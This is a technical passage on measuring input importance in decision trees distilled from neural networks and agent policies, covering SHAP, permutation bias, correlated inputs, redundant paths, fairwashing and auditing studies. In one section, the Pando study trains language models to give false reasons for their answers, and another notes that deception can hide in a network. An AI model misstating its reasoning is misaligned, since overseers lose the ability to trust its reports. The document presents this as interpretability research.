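$x_2$ scores higher because of the order of the tests. Neither input reveals much without the other, so the input tested second gets the credit for both. If $x_2$ is at the root instead, the first split removes none of the 0.5 and the splits on $x_1$ remove all of it, so $x_1$ gets 100% and $x_2$ gets 0%. Both trees are fitted to the same data and give the same answer in every case.

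*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that an input's score can even fall when its effect grows. In the paper's example, trees predict disease risk from fever and cough, with equal numbers of patients in the four possible groups. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, and predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. With variance as the measure of impurity, fever scores 400 and cough 800.

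The second tree adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough. Cough is now the better first split, so it moves to the root, where it scores 625, and fever moves to the lower position, where it scores 800. Cough matters more than before and more than fever, but its score has fallen and now ranks second. Lundberg and colleagues call such a measure inconsistent, and split counts have the same fault.

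### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ignores the structure of the tree and looks only at its outputs. It shuffles the values of one input among the cases, leaves the other inputs alone, and measures how much worse the tree does:

$$P(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the tree, $y_i$ is the label of case $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the same case with a shuffled value for input $j$. For a classifier, the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $P(j)$ is the drop in accuracy, or in fidelity if the labels come from a network.

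The 100-case tree is 100% accurate before shuffling, and changing either input always flips its answer. The drop in accuracy from shuffling an input therefore equals the chance that shuffling changes its value. Half the cases have a low $x_1$, so shuffling changes it half the time and accuracy falls by 0.50. For $x_2$, which is low in 80 cases and high in 20, the drop is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

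This reverses the impurity ranking. Permutation importance puts $x_1$ first because $x_1$ varies more among these cases, while impurity importance puts $x_2$ first because the tree tests it last. A tree with $x_2$ at the root would get the same permutation scores, which is an advantage if the question is what the tree does rather than the order in which it tests the inputs. But the scores still depend on the set of cases. With 25 cases in each cell, both inputs would score 0.50.

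A single shuffle is also random. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds before interpreting the result.

### SHAP values

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, divides the credit for one output among the inputs with a method from game theory. It starts from the average output over all cases and reveals the inputs one by one, recording how far each moves the expected output. Because the order affects the result, it averages over all possible orders. For input $i$ out of $M$ inputs,

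$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of inputs that exclude $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

If Left counts as 0 and Right as 1, the average output of the 100-case tree is 0.5. For a case in which both inputs are low, revealing $x_1$ first lowers the expected output to 0.2, and revealing $x_2$ then lowers it to 0. In the other order, revealing $x_2$ changes nothing, and revealing $x_1$ then lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0. Averaged over the two orders, $x_1$ contributes −0.4 and $x_2$ contributes −0.1, which sum to the total change of −0.5.

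All 80 cases with a low $x_2$ have the same split, apart from the signs. In the 20 cases with a high $x_2$, the sizes swap to 0.4 for $x_2$ and 0.1 for $x_1$. Averaging the sizes over all 100 cases gives 0.34 for $x_1$ and 0.16 for $x_2$. The global score is higher for $x_1$, but the local scores show, as the other measures can't, that $x_2$ matters most in the cases where it takes its rarer value.

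Lundberg and colleagues also separate each input's own effect from the effects of pairs of inputs. In this tree, $x_2$ gets all its credit from its combination with $x_1$ and never has an effect of its own, which explains why it looked worthless at the root.

Impurity importance is comparable to using only one order, the one in which the tree tests its inputs. SHAP averages over all orders, which removes the fault in the fever example. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives each symptom 30 points in the first tree, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the second. Lundberg and colleagues proved that SHAP is the only consistent way to divide the output into a sum if the parts must add up to the output and a missing input must get nothing.

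They also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the rise in risk between the symptoms. The most common answer was to give them equal credit. The study and the tree are both small, so the result supports little more than the claim that SHAP divides credit intuitively between two symptoms.

The time needed to calculate SHAP values directly doubles with every extra input. Tree SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for trees, takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. It calculated the SHAP values for one output of a model of 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds, so computing time is no obstacle for a single tree.

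Even SHAP gives only one number per input, which hides that two inputs may be useful only together. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) instead scores a set of inputs by the probability that the model gives the same answer to two random cases that agree on every input in the set. In the 100-case example, $x_1$ alone scores 0.68 and $x_2$ alone scores 0.5, which is no better than the empty set, but the pair scores 1.

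If the cases are spread evenly, each input alone scores 0.5, so neither stands out in a search that adds one input at a time. Koriche and Bounia's method searches for combinations directly and found the best set for neural networks more often than the one-at-a-time search, especially when it could use more inputs. Their guarantee assumes that the inputs are independent, which measurements of a moving object rarely are.

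### Inputs with many possible values

CART tends to split on inputs with many distinct values, as Loh describes, and this bias carries over to any score based on its splits. Strobl and colleagues measured the effect with 120 simulated cases and five inputs: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the inputs was related to the label, so a fair measure would have scored them equally. Across 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. Split counts showed the same bias less strongly.

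Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category input informative, so that the chance of a positive label was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify it. The informative input allowed only one split, while the useless input with four categories allowed seven and the one with twenty allowed more than half a million.

These scores came from random forests, but the bias starts in the individual trees. When Strobl and colleagues grew single CART trees on the data whose inputs were unrelated to the outcome, the choice of input was already heavily biased.

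Permutation importance has a milder form of the problem. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data From PISA Interactive Problem-Solving*, a study of students' logs from computer-based tests, describes it as free of this bias, which is true only of the average over many runs. Strobl and colleagues found that useless inputs scored close to zero on average, but in a single run the scores of inputs with many categories varied so widely that a useless input could outscore the informative one. With a weak effect (a 45% chance of a positive label against 55%), permutation importance in an ordinary forest ranked the informative input first in only 19% of runs, about what guessing among five inputs would achieve.

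One remedy is to use conditional inference trees, which choose the input with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories before looking for the best split. In forests of these trees, each grown on a random subset of the data drawn without replacement, the informative input ranked first in 37% of runs when its effect was weak and 99% when it was strong. Another remedy is to keep the usual trees and correct the importance score. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a version of impurity importance for forests that is unbiased with respect to the number of categories and almost as fast to compute as the standard one.

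Someone who distills a network can also reduce the bias by having the network label more cases. Small samples produce splits that look good by luck, so the bias should be small in a tree such as TREPAN's, which has thousands of artificial cases at every node. It is likely to be worst in the lower nodes of a tree fitted to a fixed log, particularly when the log mixes on/off inputs with continuous ones.

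### Correlated inputs

Suppose a cart-pole agent also observes how far the tip of the pole is to the left or right of its hinge. For small angles, this distance is almost exactly proportional to the pole's angle, so a tree can use either input. If the tree tests the angle and never the distance, the distance scores zero on every split-based measure. It also scores zero on permutation importance, because shuffling an input that the tree never tests can't change its output. If the tree tests the angle in some nodes and the distance in others, the importance is divided between them, and each looks less important than the angle would alone.

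An importance score of zero for the distance correctly describes the tree, which ignores that input, but not what the task requires or what information the distance carries.

When inputs are correlated, a tree may split on one that doesn't matter. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of twelve inputs, with correlations of 0.9 among the first four. The fourth input had a weight of zero, but when several inputs were available to the trees, they split first on the fourth more often than on the fifth, an independent input with a weight of −5.

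CART preferred the useless fourth input to the fifth because the fourth was correlated with three inputs that did affect the outcome. Those three had weights of 5, 5 and 2, so the fourth input's covariance with the outcome was $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, while the fifth's was only −5. CART scores inputs at the root by this kind of association, which does not distinguish causes from inputs that are merely correlated with them. The preference was weaker further down the trees, where CART had often already split on the real causes, but it did not disappear.

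A forest tends to overrate whole groups of correlated inputs. It grows many trees and often withholds some inputs from a split, so every member of a group gets used somewhere. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out that whether this counts as a bias depends on the application. In genetics, high scores for a cluster of correlated markers may help to locate the variant that matters. A single tree has the opposite problem, since it may leave out most of the group.

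The common check of removing an input and refitting the tree fails when another input is a close substitute. If the angle is removed, the new tree uses the distance and does just as well, and removing only the distance changes nothing. Both inputs then seem dispensable, although the pole would fall if the tree had neither. It is better to find the groups of correlated inputs first, then remove or shuffle each group as a whole. Growing the tree repeatedly also helps, since close substitutes tend to replace each other from run to run.

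### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Correlation also makes permutation importance less reliable for the inputs that the tree does use, because shuffling one input breaks its correlation with the others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. After shuffling, the score depends as much on the model's predictions for pregnant men as on those for pregnant women. The training data included no pregnant men, so the predictions for them are arbitrary, but they count fully towards the score.

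Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects importance rankings, using an outcome with known weights. Five of the ten inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Both ranked the inputs correctly when all of them were independent. A linear model ranked them correctly with or without the correlation, because its formula happened to be right even where there were no data.

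Ordinary shuffling can greatly overstate an input's importance. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predicted Boston house prices with a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. A zoning variable scored about 220 under ordinary shuffling, which ranked it as the most important input, but 0.72 when they allowed only realistic values.

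SHAP did no better on that model. The model predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) for a house priced at 8.8, but SHAP gave the house's tax rate a value of 448. The calculation used invented houses, including one with a predicted price of about −1,000.

A tree can't predict a price of −1,000 unless one of its leaves contains that value, which probably explains why the random forest in the same comparison was much less affected. Trees make a less obvious error by assigning an impossible case to a leaf whose prediction was chosen for other cases. Tree SHAP can make the same error. If a tree tests employment first and age second, and the calculation hides a child's employment status, the algorithm sends the child down the "retired" branch with a weight equal to the share of retired people in the whole data set.

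The remedies all restrict the shuffling. Strobl and colleagues' 2008 method divides the cases into groups with similar values of the correlated inputs, using the tree's thresholds as boundaries, and shuffles only within each group. In their simulation, this brought the scores much closer to the true weights, though correlated inputs with little or no effect still scored somewhat too high. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each input from the others and shuffle only the prediction error. They first convert all values to a bell-curve scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the data.

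However, restricted shuffling also changes what the score measures, which is now only what an input adds to the others. In Borgonovo and colleagues' version of the ten-input test, the correct restricted score for each of the two correlated inputs is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the inputs are independent, even though the weights are the same in both cases.

For the cart-pole tree that tests the angle and ignores the distance, restricted shuffling would assign almost no importance to either input, because the distance already determines the angle. This method is useful for checking whether the angle carries information that no other input does. A reader who wants to know whether the tree depends on the angle should use ordinary shuffling, despite its impossible cases, or look at the tree's tests.

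### Conditions that a decision did not need

The usual explanation for a single decision is the path from the root to the leaf. Most rule-based tools, including *ReasonX*, present the tests along that path as the reason for the output. That rule is always true, but it can name inputs that made no difference.

The smallest example is a tree for "$x_1$ or $x_2$", which should answer 1 if at least one input is 1:

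```
x1 = 1 ?
├─ yes: answer 1
└─ no:  x2 = 1 ?
        ├─ yes: answer 1
        └─ no:  answer 0
```

If $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the path through the tree gives the reason "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$". But $x_2 = 1$ alone guarantees the answer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that $x_1 = 0$ contributed to it. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) calls such a path redundant. It defines a proper explanation as a set of conditions that guarantees the answer but would no longer do so if any condition were removed.

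A better learning algorithm can't always keep unnecessary conditions out of a tree's paths. Every case goes through the root test, even if that test doesn't affect its result. Izza and colleagues consider the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$ and $x_4$", and so on for more pairs. With four inputs, the case 1, 0, 1, 1 follows a path that tests all four, although the last two are enough to determine the answer. With $n$ inputs, a path can contain $n$ conditions when two are enough, even though no node in the tree is superfluous.

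They measured how common this is with two programs on dozens of public data sets. One program, Interpretable AI, searches for optimal trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. On average, 32.1% of its paths were redundant. The other, ITI, grows deeper trees with a greedy method, and 46.9% of its paths were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, and in the worst trees 89% and 98%. (Possible inputs are not the same as actual cases, which may be concentrated on a few paths.)

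Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, also found at least one redundant path in each of 24 example trees from textbooks and papers. Trees that other researchers had proved optimal contained redundant paths too. In an optimal tree for judging tic-tac-toe positions, three quarters of the paths were redundant.

Paths in deep trees contain more unnecessary tests. One path in a tree for diagnosing thyroid disease had 40 tests, but five or six inputs were enough to guarantee the answer. Some of the 40 tests were repeats, since deep trees often test the same input more than once. In another tree, a path of ten tests had 39 different minimal explanations, each with two to four inputs, so there may be no single answer to which inputs decided a case.

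Removing the unnecessary conditions is easy. The program drops one condition and follows every branch that the remaining ones allow. If all the leaves it reaches give the same answer, it removes the condition. It must test the conditions one at a time, because removing one can make another necessary. For the Interpretable AI trees, the removal took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

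Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This seems too harsh, since removing the unneeded inputs from a path takes a fraction of a second. But anyone who skips this step will often name too many inputs as important.

A path can pass the test and still include a condition that a particular state doesn't need. In the small cart-pole tree, the path "angular velocity at most 0, angle at most 0.02" needs both conditions. But when the pole leans left by 0.05, the tree pushes left whatever the angular velocity is. An explanation that uses the state's actual values therefore needs only "the angle is −0.05", which is shorter than any explanation built from the path's conditions.

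### When the cases are states an agent visits

Apart from position and split counts, all the global scores above are averages over cases. The data set usually fixes the average when the cases are patients, but an average over states depends on which policy was acting when the states were recorded.

The small cart-pole tree shows how much this can matter. Assume that the angular velocity is equally often positive and negative, whatever the angle, and that the pole leans equally often to each side. A steady controller might keep the pole within 0.02 radians of upright in 95% of states, while a clumsy one, such as an early student in DAgger, might manage 20%. Shuffling each input then changes the tree's action in these shares of states:

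| States recorded from | Shuffling the angular velocity | Shuffling the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Steady controller | 47.5% | 4.9% |
| Clumsy controller | 10% | 48% |

The tree is the same in both rows. With the steady controller's states, the angular velocity seems about ten times as important as the angle, but with the clumsy controller's states, the angle seems nearly five times as important. An importance score for a policy therefore means little unless we know which policy produced the states.

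The few dangerous states in a good controller's records barely affect impurity and permutation importance scores. Suppose a driving agent has 1,000 recorded states. In 990 of them, it steers left or right equally often, depending on its position in the lane. In the other 10, spread evenly across the lane, an obstacle is close and it brakes. A tree that tests position at the root and distance below it reproduces all 1,000 actions. Position gets 96% of the impurity importance and distance gets 4%. Shuffling the position changes the action in about half the states, while shuffling the distance changes it in 2%. Distance to the obstacle scores low on both measures, even though a car that ignored it would crash.

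Weighting each state by the loss a wrong action would cause there corrects this. If failing to brake has a loss of 100 and any other wrong action has a loss of 1, shuffling the distance adds about 1.0 to the average loss per state and shuffling the position adds about 0.5, so the ranking reverses. VIPER's resampling has a similar effect on impurity importance. If emergencies have a weight of 100 and other states a weight of 1, emergencies make up half of the resampled records. CART then splits on distance at the root, and distance gets about 60% of the importance. Impurity scores from a VIPER tree are therefore not directly comparable with those from a DAgger tree.

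Milani and colleagues describe a related method by Amir and Amir, which summarizes an agent's behavior for people. It chooses which moments to show by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in a state, and avoids repeating similar situations. The same gap could also weight importance scores, with the same limits as VIPER's weights.

Two other remedies need no Q-values. One is to calculate the scores separately for ordinary and dangerous states, which in the driving example would show that distance decides every emergency. The other is to shuffle one input while the tree acts and measure how much the return falls. The resulting loss includes the consequences of each mistake, but with the input shuffled the agent soon reaches states it would normally avoid, so the result partly measures how well the tree recovers.

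None of these methods can find a danger that is missing from the records. If no obstacle appears in any recorded drive, testing the distance to an obstacle does not improve CART's fit, so that distance scores zero on every measure, however the analyst weights the states.

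## Whether the tree's important inputs are also the network's

An input that scores highly in a distilled tree may not be important to the network, even when the tree imitates the network well. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) measured the importance of inputs to a neural policy and to a tree distilled from it, and found that the two relied on different inputs.

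### A power grid controller and its copy

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how the grid is wired. Lines, generators and loads connect to buses (shared conductors) at substations, and moving one to another bus redirects power. Dmitruka and Freivalds used a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Every five minutes, the agent chose among 219 switching actions. Its inputs included each line's loading as a share of its limit and the bus each element was connected to.

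The teacher was a PPO network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Its reward favoured survival and spare line capacity. Dmitruka and Freivalds built the tree's training set only from states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, because the choice of action hardly matters in calm states. For each state they sampled three actions from the teacher's action probabilities, so one state could appear with contradictory labels. They fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest of 100 much larger trees.

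The tree used all 100 leaves and reached a depth of 18. It chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3% of test states and one of the teacher's top three in 99.9%. All the controllers then ran the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each:

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived (of 6,048) | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Teacher | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
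| Tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree earned 23% more reward than its teacher but relied on different inputs, so its importance ranking would mislead someone trying to understand the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds calculated permutation importance for both. The teacher's most important input was the loading of line 11, and line loadings were its most important group, whereas the tree's most important input was the bus assignment of one element, and bus assignments dominated its ranking. Bus assignments also dominated the tree's ranking by impurity importance, making up 14 of the top 20 inputs, while line loadings made up only two.

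### What the 78.3% consists of

One leaf holds 89.6% of the samples and always gives action 147, which rewires substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves give action 67, which rewires substation 3. These two actions were also the teacher's most frequent.

This makes the fidelity figure less impressive than it sounds. If the big leaf holds the same share of test states, the other 99 leaves hold 10.4%. Even if the tree matches the teacher on all of those, its matches in the big leaf must make up at least 78.3 − 10.4 = 67.9% of all test states. A controller that always chose action 147 would therefore match the teacher at least 67.9% of the time, and the other 99 leaves add at most about ten points. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report this baseline. The top-three figure is even less impressive, because a tree that mostly picks between the teacher's two most frequent actions will rarely choose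 one outside the teacher's top three.

The big leaf also suggests why different inputs matter to the tree and the teacher. The tests near the root concern bus assignments, and tests on other quantities, such as demand, appear only further down. So in about nine states out of ten the tree seems to choose its action without testing any line's loading. The teacher may use line loadings to make finer distinctions that the tree leaves out, which would account for some of the 21.7% of states where the two disagree. Alternatively, the bus assignments may carry the same information as the loadings. The published results can't separate these explanations, but refitting the tree without the bus assignments would help, because its fidelity should hardly fall if the loadings carry the same information.

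The sampling may have contributed too. Every recorded state has a heavily loaded line, so the tree had no examples of how the teacher behaves when all the lines are lightly loaded.

Dmitruka and Freivalds give three reasons why the students could beat their teacher. First, the teacher hadn't finished learning and still chose partly at random, while the students always take the same action in the same state. The entropy of the teacher's action probabilities had fallen from 5.35 to 1.40, about that of an even choice among four actions. Second, the stress filter focused the students' capacity on decisions that matter. Third, trees are well suited to on/off inputs such as bus assignments, which may give a simpler signal than line loadings.

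Running the teacher with its most probable action at every step would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness. Close imitation seems to have mattered little, since the forest matched the teacher's top action in only 63.3% of test states but survived 472,804 steps in total, two more than the tree. The tree and the forest probably got the same few switching decisions right.

The tree may even have earned its higher reward by relying on different inputs than the teacher did. But Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on wiring could generalize poorly when the same wiring occurs under different electrical conditions. In one episode that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of the line's limit.

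### How a perfect copy can use the wrong input

Correlated inputs can produce the same mismatch even when fidelity is 100%. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal in the data. The network outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$. Their outputs always match on the data, although they use different inputs. Shuffling $x_2$ changes the network's output about half the time but never changes the explanation's.

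The two rules come apart only in cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have different signs. If both inputs follow a standard bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, the rules agree on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

of cases. That is 95.5% when $r$ is 0.99, 85.6% when it is 0.9, and 50% when the inputs are independent. A tree can thus reach a fidelity of 95% without testing the only input that the network uses.

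CART cannot avoid this using only the recorded cases. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ separate the network's answers equally well, its choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties. In the power grid, the link between wiring and loading also depends partly on the policy. If the teacher sets up a certain wiring only when a certain line is overloaded, the two will occur together in the recorded cases, but they may not when another controller does the switching.

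Lakkaraju and Bastani also showed that such explanations can mislead people. Their model used race and gender, among other inputs, to predict which defendants were risky to release on bail. The model was a set of readable rules, but most participants saw only an explanation of it. One explanation left out race and gender and used prior jail terms and missed court dates, which the model ignored. This explanation still matched the model's predictions on 98.2% of test cases, because other inputs carried much of the same information.

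Of the law students who saw the model's actual rules, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation. Only 41 people took part, divided among four versions, but the gap is very large. A model's bias can also be hidden in less extreme cases. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a 2021 study of explanations that hide unfairness, used simple models as stand-ins for networks and other complex models on four data sets. The simple models were less than half as unfair as the originals, yet their fidelity stayed above 81% on one data set and above 90% on the others.

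The problem also affects policies that behave identically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks on the same examples of a taxi picking up and delivering passengers, changing only the random seed. They compared the networks with a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of reaching it. In the original task of five deliveries, 82 networks behaved identically, but their rankings of the inputs differed. Among the networks in the published table, the fuel level ranked second or third, and the taxi's horizontal position anywhere from second to fourth.

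A tree that reproduced the 82 networks' shared behaviour would copy all of them perfectly, but its single ranking of the inputs couldn't match all of theirs. The networks' rankings came from saliency, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in an input, so some of the differences between them might never affect an action. But the networks did behave differently outside the original task. When Gross and colleagues tested five of the matching networks on seven deliveries instead of five, the networks' probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94.

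### Many good trees, different rankings

The choice of tree adds a further source of error. Many trees can fit the same data almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found a way to list all the good trees instead of returning just one. They score a tree by its error rate plus a price per leaf, as in CART's pruning, and keep every tree $t$ that satisfies

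$$\text{Obj}(t) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{Obj}(t^*),$$

where $t^*$ is the best tree. If the best score is 0.20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the set contains every tree that scores 0.21 or less. It can be enormous. For COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, one setting with a margin of 15% gave about a trillion trees.

With the whole set of good trees available, Xin and colleagues could calculate each input's lowest and highest importance across those trees, a range called model class reliance. In a survey about accepting a coupon for a bar, the inputs recording how often people went to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum importance, so every good tree depended on them. A single tree gives only one point in the range and doesn't show how wide the range is. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) similarly criticizes standard importance measures for applying only to the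 model at hand.

A single good tree is a fair guide to which few inputs matter but a poor guide to their order. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) compared importance scores from the best tree with scores from the best 10,000 trees on 29 data sets. It measured an input's importance by withholding it and checking how much worse the best remaining trees became. The five most important inputs were largely the same on 19 data sets, but the full rankings were similar on only five (a Kendall's tau of at least 0.7, or about 85% of pairs of inputs in the same order). When the best 100 trees were used instead of one, the top five inputs largely matched on 26 data sets and the full rankings were similar on 17.

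The same calculation works when the labels come from a network. If an input is important in every small tree that imitates the network well, such trees need it to match the network on the recorded states. If its importance ranges from zero to high across these trees, other inputs can replace it, but comparing the trees doesn't show which of these inputs the network uses. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, some trees that reproduce every recorded answer test only $x_1$ and others test only $x_2$.

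### Testing methods on rules that are known

Nobody knows the true rule behind an ordinary neural policy, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right inputs. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training language models to follow rules they had chosen. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as brand, colour and price. Each copy learned a different random decision tree of depth 1 to 4, using one to four of the fields. They kept only the copies that followed their tree in more than 95% of test cases.

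Some copies also learned to give the true reason for their answers, some learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and some learned no reasons. A language model acting as auditor received ten of a copy's answers and the output of one interpretability method, then wrote the rule it inferred. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions were right and an F1 score for how well the inferred rule named the correct fields.

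| Evidence in addition to ten answers | Accuracy, no reasons trained | Field F1, no reasons trained | Field F1, false reasons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4% | 65.7% | 56.2% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
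| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% | 65.6% |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would shift the model between yes and no. Relevance patching is a refined version of this, and both methods helped. The logit lens translates a network's intermediate states into words, sparse autoencoders break those states into candidate features, and circuit tracing maps the connections between such features. None of the three did reliably better than the ten answers alone. When the models had learned to give true reasons, asking them for the reason worked best, with an F1 of 80.5%.

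Zhong and colleagues then examined why the scores varied, using five of the fields in the car task. Whether a field was in the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens, which tended to give the same fields high scores whatever the rule was. A test with only one planted rule could have missed this, because a method that always gives "price" a high score looks accurate when the rule uses price.

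The results also show that accuracy can hide mistakes about inputs. Relevance patching raised accuracy by only 4.7 percentage points over the ten answers alone, but it raised field F1 by 16.8 points. For rules of depth 4, accuracy was close to 60% with every method, while F1 ranged from about 32% to 57%. Scoring the inputs directly is therefore a better way to check whether a distilled tree has found the right ones, but it requires a network whose rule is known.

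*Pando* also tested a simple relative of distillation, which sampled many decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combined their votes. Without trained reasons, its F1 was 68.0%, better than using the ten answers alone but below both gradient methods. This is weak evidence about distillation, which normally uses thousands of answers. The method also benefited from assuming, correctly, that the rule was a tree.

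These results do not show that language models contain trees, and Zhong and colleagues say they make no such claim. The models were trained to give the planted tree's answers, but they may compute those answers in some other way. The planted tree is still a reliable record of which fields affect the output, which is all the test requires. The test is easier than most real cases because the fields are few and clearly labelled, and the number fields are drawn at random from fixed ranges. Power grid inputs depend on one another far more. A closer test for tree policies would plant a known rule in a network whose inputs are correlated, distill the network into a tree, and count how many of that tree's inputs are in the rule.

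### Checks on the network itself

The most direct check is to change one input, leave the others alone, and see whether the network's output changes. In the example with two equal inputs, a single case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ is enough to tell the rules apart. (The next section describes an experiment of this kind in Pong.)

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani prove a general version in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020). Suppose the numerical outputs of a model and its explanation differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, even under the worst permitted changes to the inputs. Then a permitted change to any one input moves the two outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, because the outputs can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ on average both before and after the change.

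A simple count gives the same result for actions. If a tree agrees with its network on 95% of the original states and 95% of the altered ones, it agrees both before and after the change in at least 90% of cases, and in those cases the change has the same effect on the tree's action as on the network's. This guarantee weakens quickly as agreement falls. Even if the power grid tree kept its 78.3% agreement on altered states, the effects would be guaranteed to match in only about 57% of cases.

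Changing one input on its own can create impossible states, as shuffling does. A line's loading can't change in a real grid unless demand, generation or wiring changes as well. An analyst can instead change the demand in the simulator and let it recalculate all the loadings, which keeps the state realistic but changes many inputs at once. Both tests are worth doing, because the direct change shows which input the network uses and the simulated one shows whether that matters in situations that can occur.

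Importance should also be measured on both models using the same method and states, because changing the states can reverse a ranking. Dmitruka and Freivalds would not have found the mismatch without this comparison. If the tree and the network rely on different but closely correlated inputs, shuffling those inputs as a group keeps this harmless difference from looking like a disagreement. Even matching rankings are only averages, and the two models may still rely on the same input in different states or respond to it in opposite directions.

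If a tree never tests race, the network may still use it. To find out, someone has to change race in the network's input and see whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, discusses the same problem with other simplified stand-ins for a network, where researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in can't conclude that the network has none.

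Testing fidelity on shifted data can reveal a substitute input without anyone having to guess which input it replaced. Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted explanations to data from one group, such as defendants in one state, and tested them on another. With a rule-based method that used only the original data, fidelity fell from 0.75 to 0.59 for bail decisions, from 0.66 to 0.51 for school records and from 0.79 to 0.61 for health records. Their own method chooses rules that still match the network after small changes to the inputs. On the bail data, the fidelity of a single set of these rules fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, which left it slightly above the other method's 0.59.

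The methods were also tested on models with known rules. On the bail data, the single rule set shared an average of 15.9 inputs with the true model, compared with 11.8 for the older method. The explanations that were more robust to changes in the data were therefore also closer to the right inputs.

When the data differ from the training data, a simplified model can perform either worse or better than the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets and then simplified their internal representations. One simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but did worse on new patterns that the original handled almost perfectly. Another did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.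 Even on new data, a simplified model should therefore be judged by how closely its predictions match the original's rather than by how well it performs.

The shift also has to break the correlation between the inputs being compared, because the two rules still agree everywhere if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both double. TREPAN draws each input separately, which reduced its fidelity on the telephone data but is useful here because it produces cases in which the usual correlations don't hold. For the power grid, the most informative test would hold the wiring fixed and vary the line loadings. The tree would probably keep choosing action 147 in most of these states, and the test would show how often the teacher chooses a different action.

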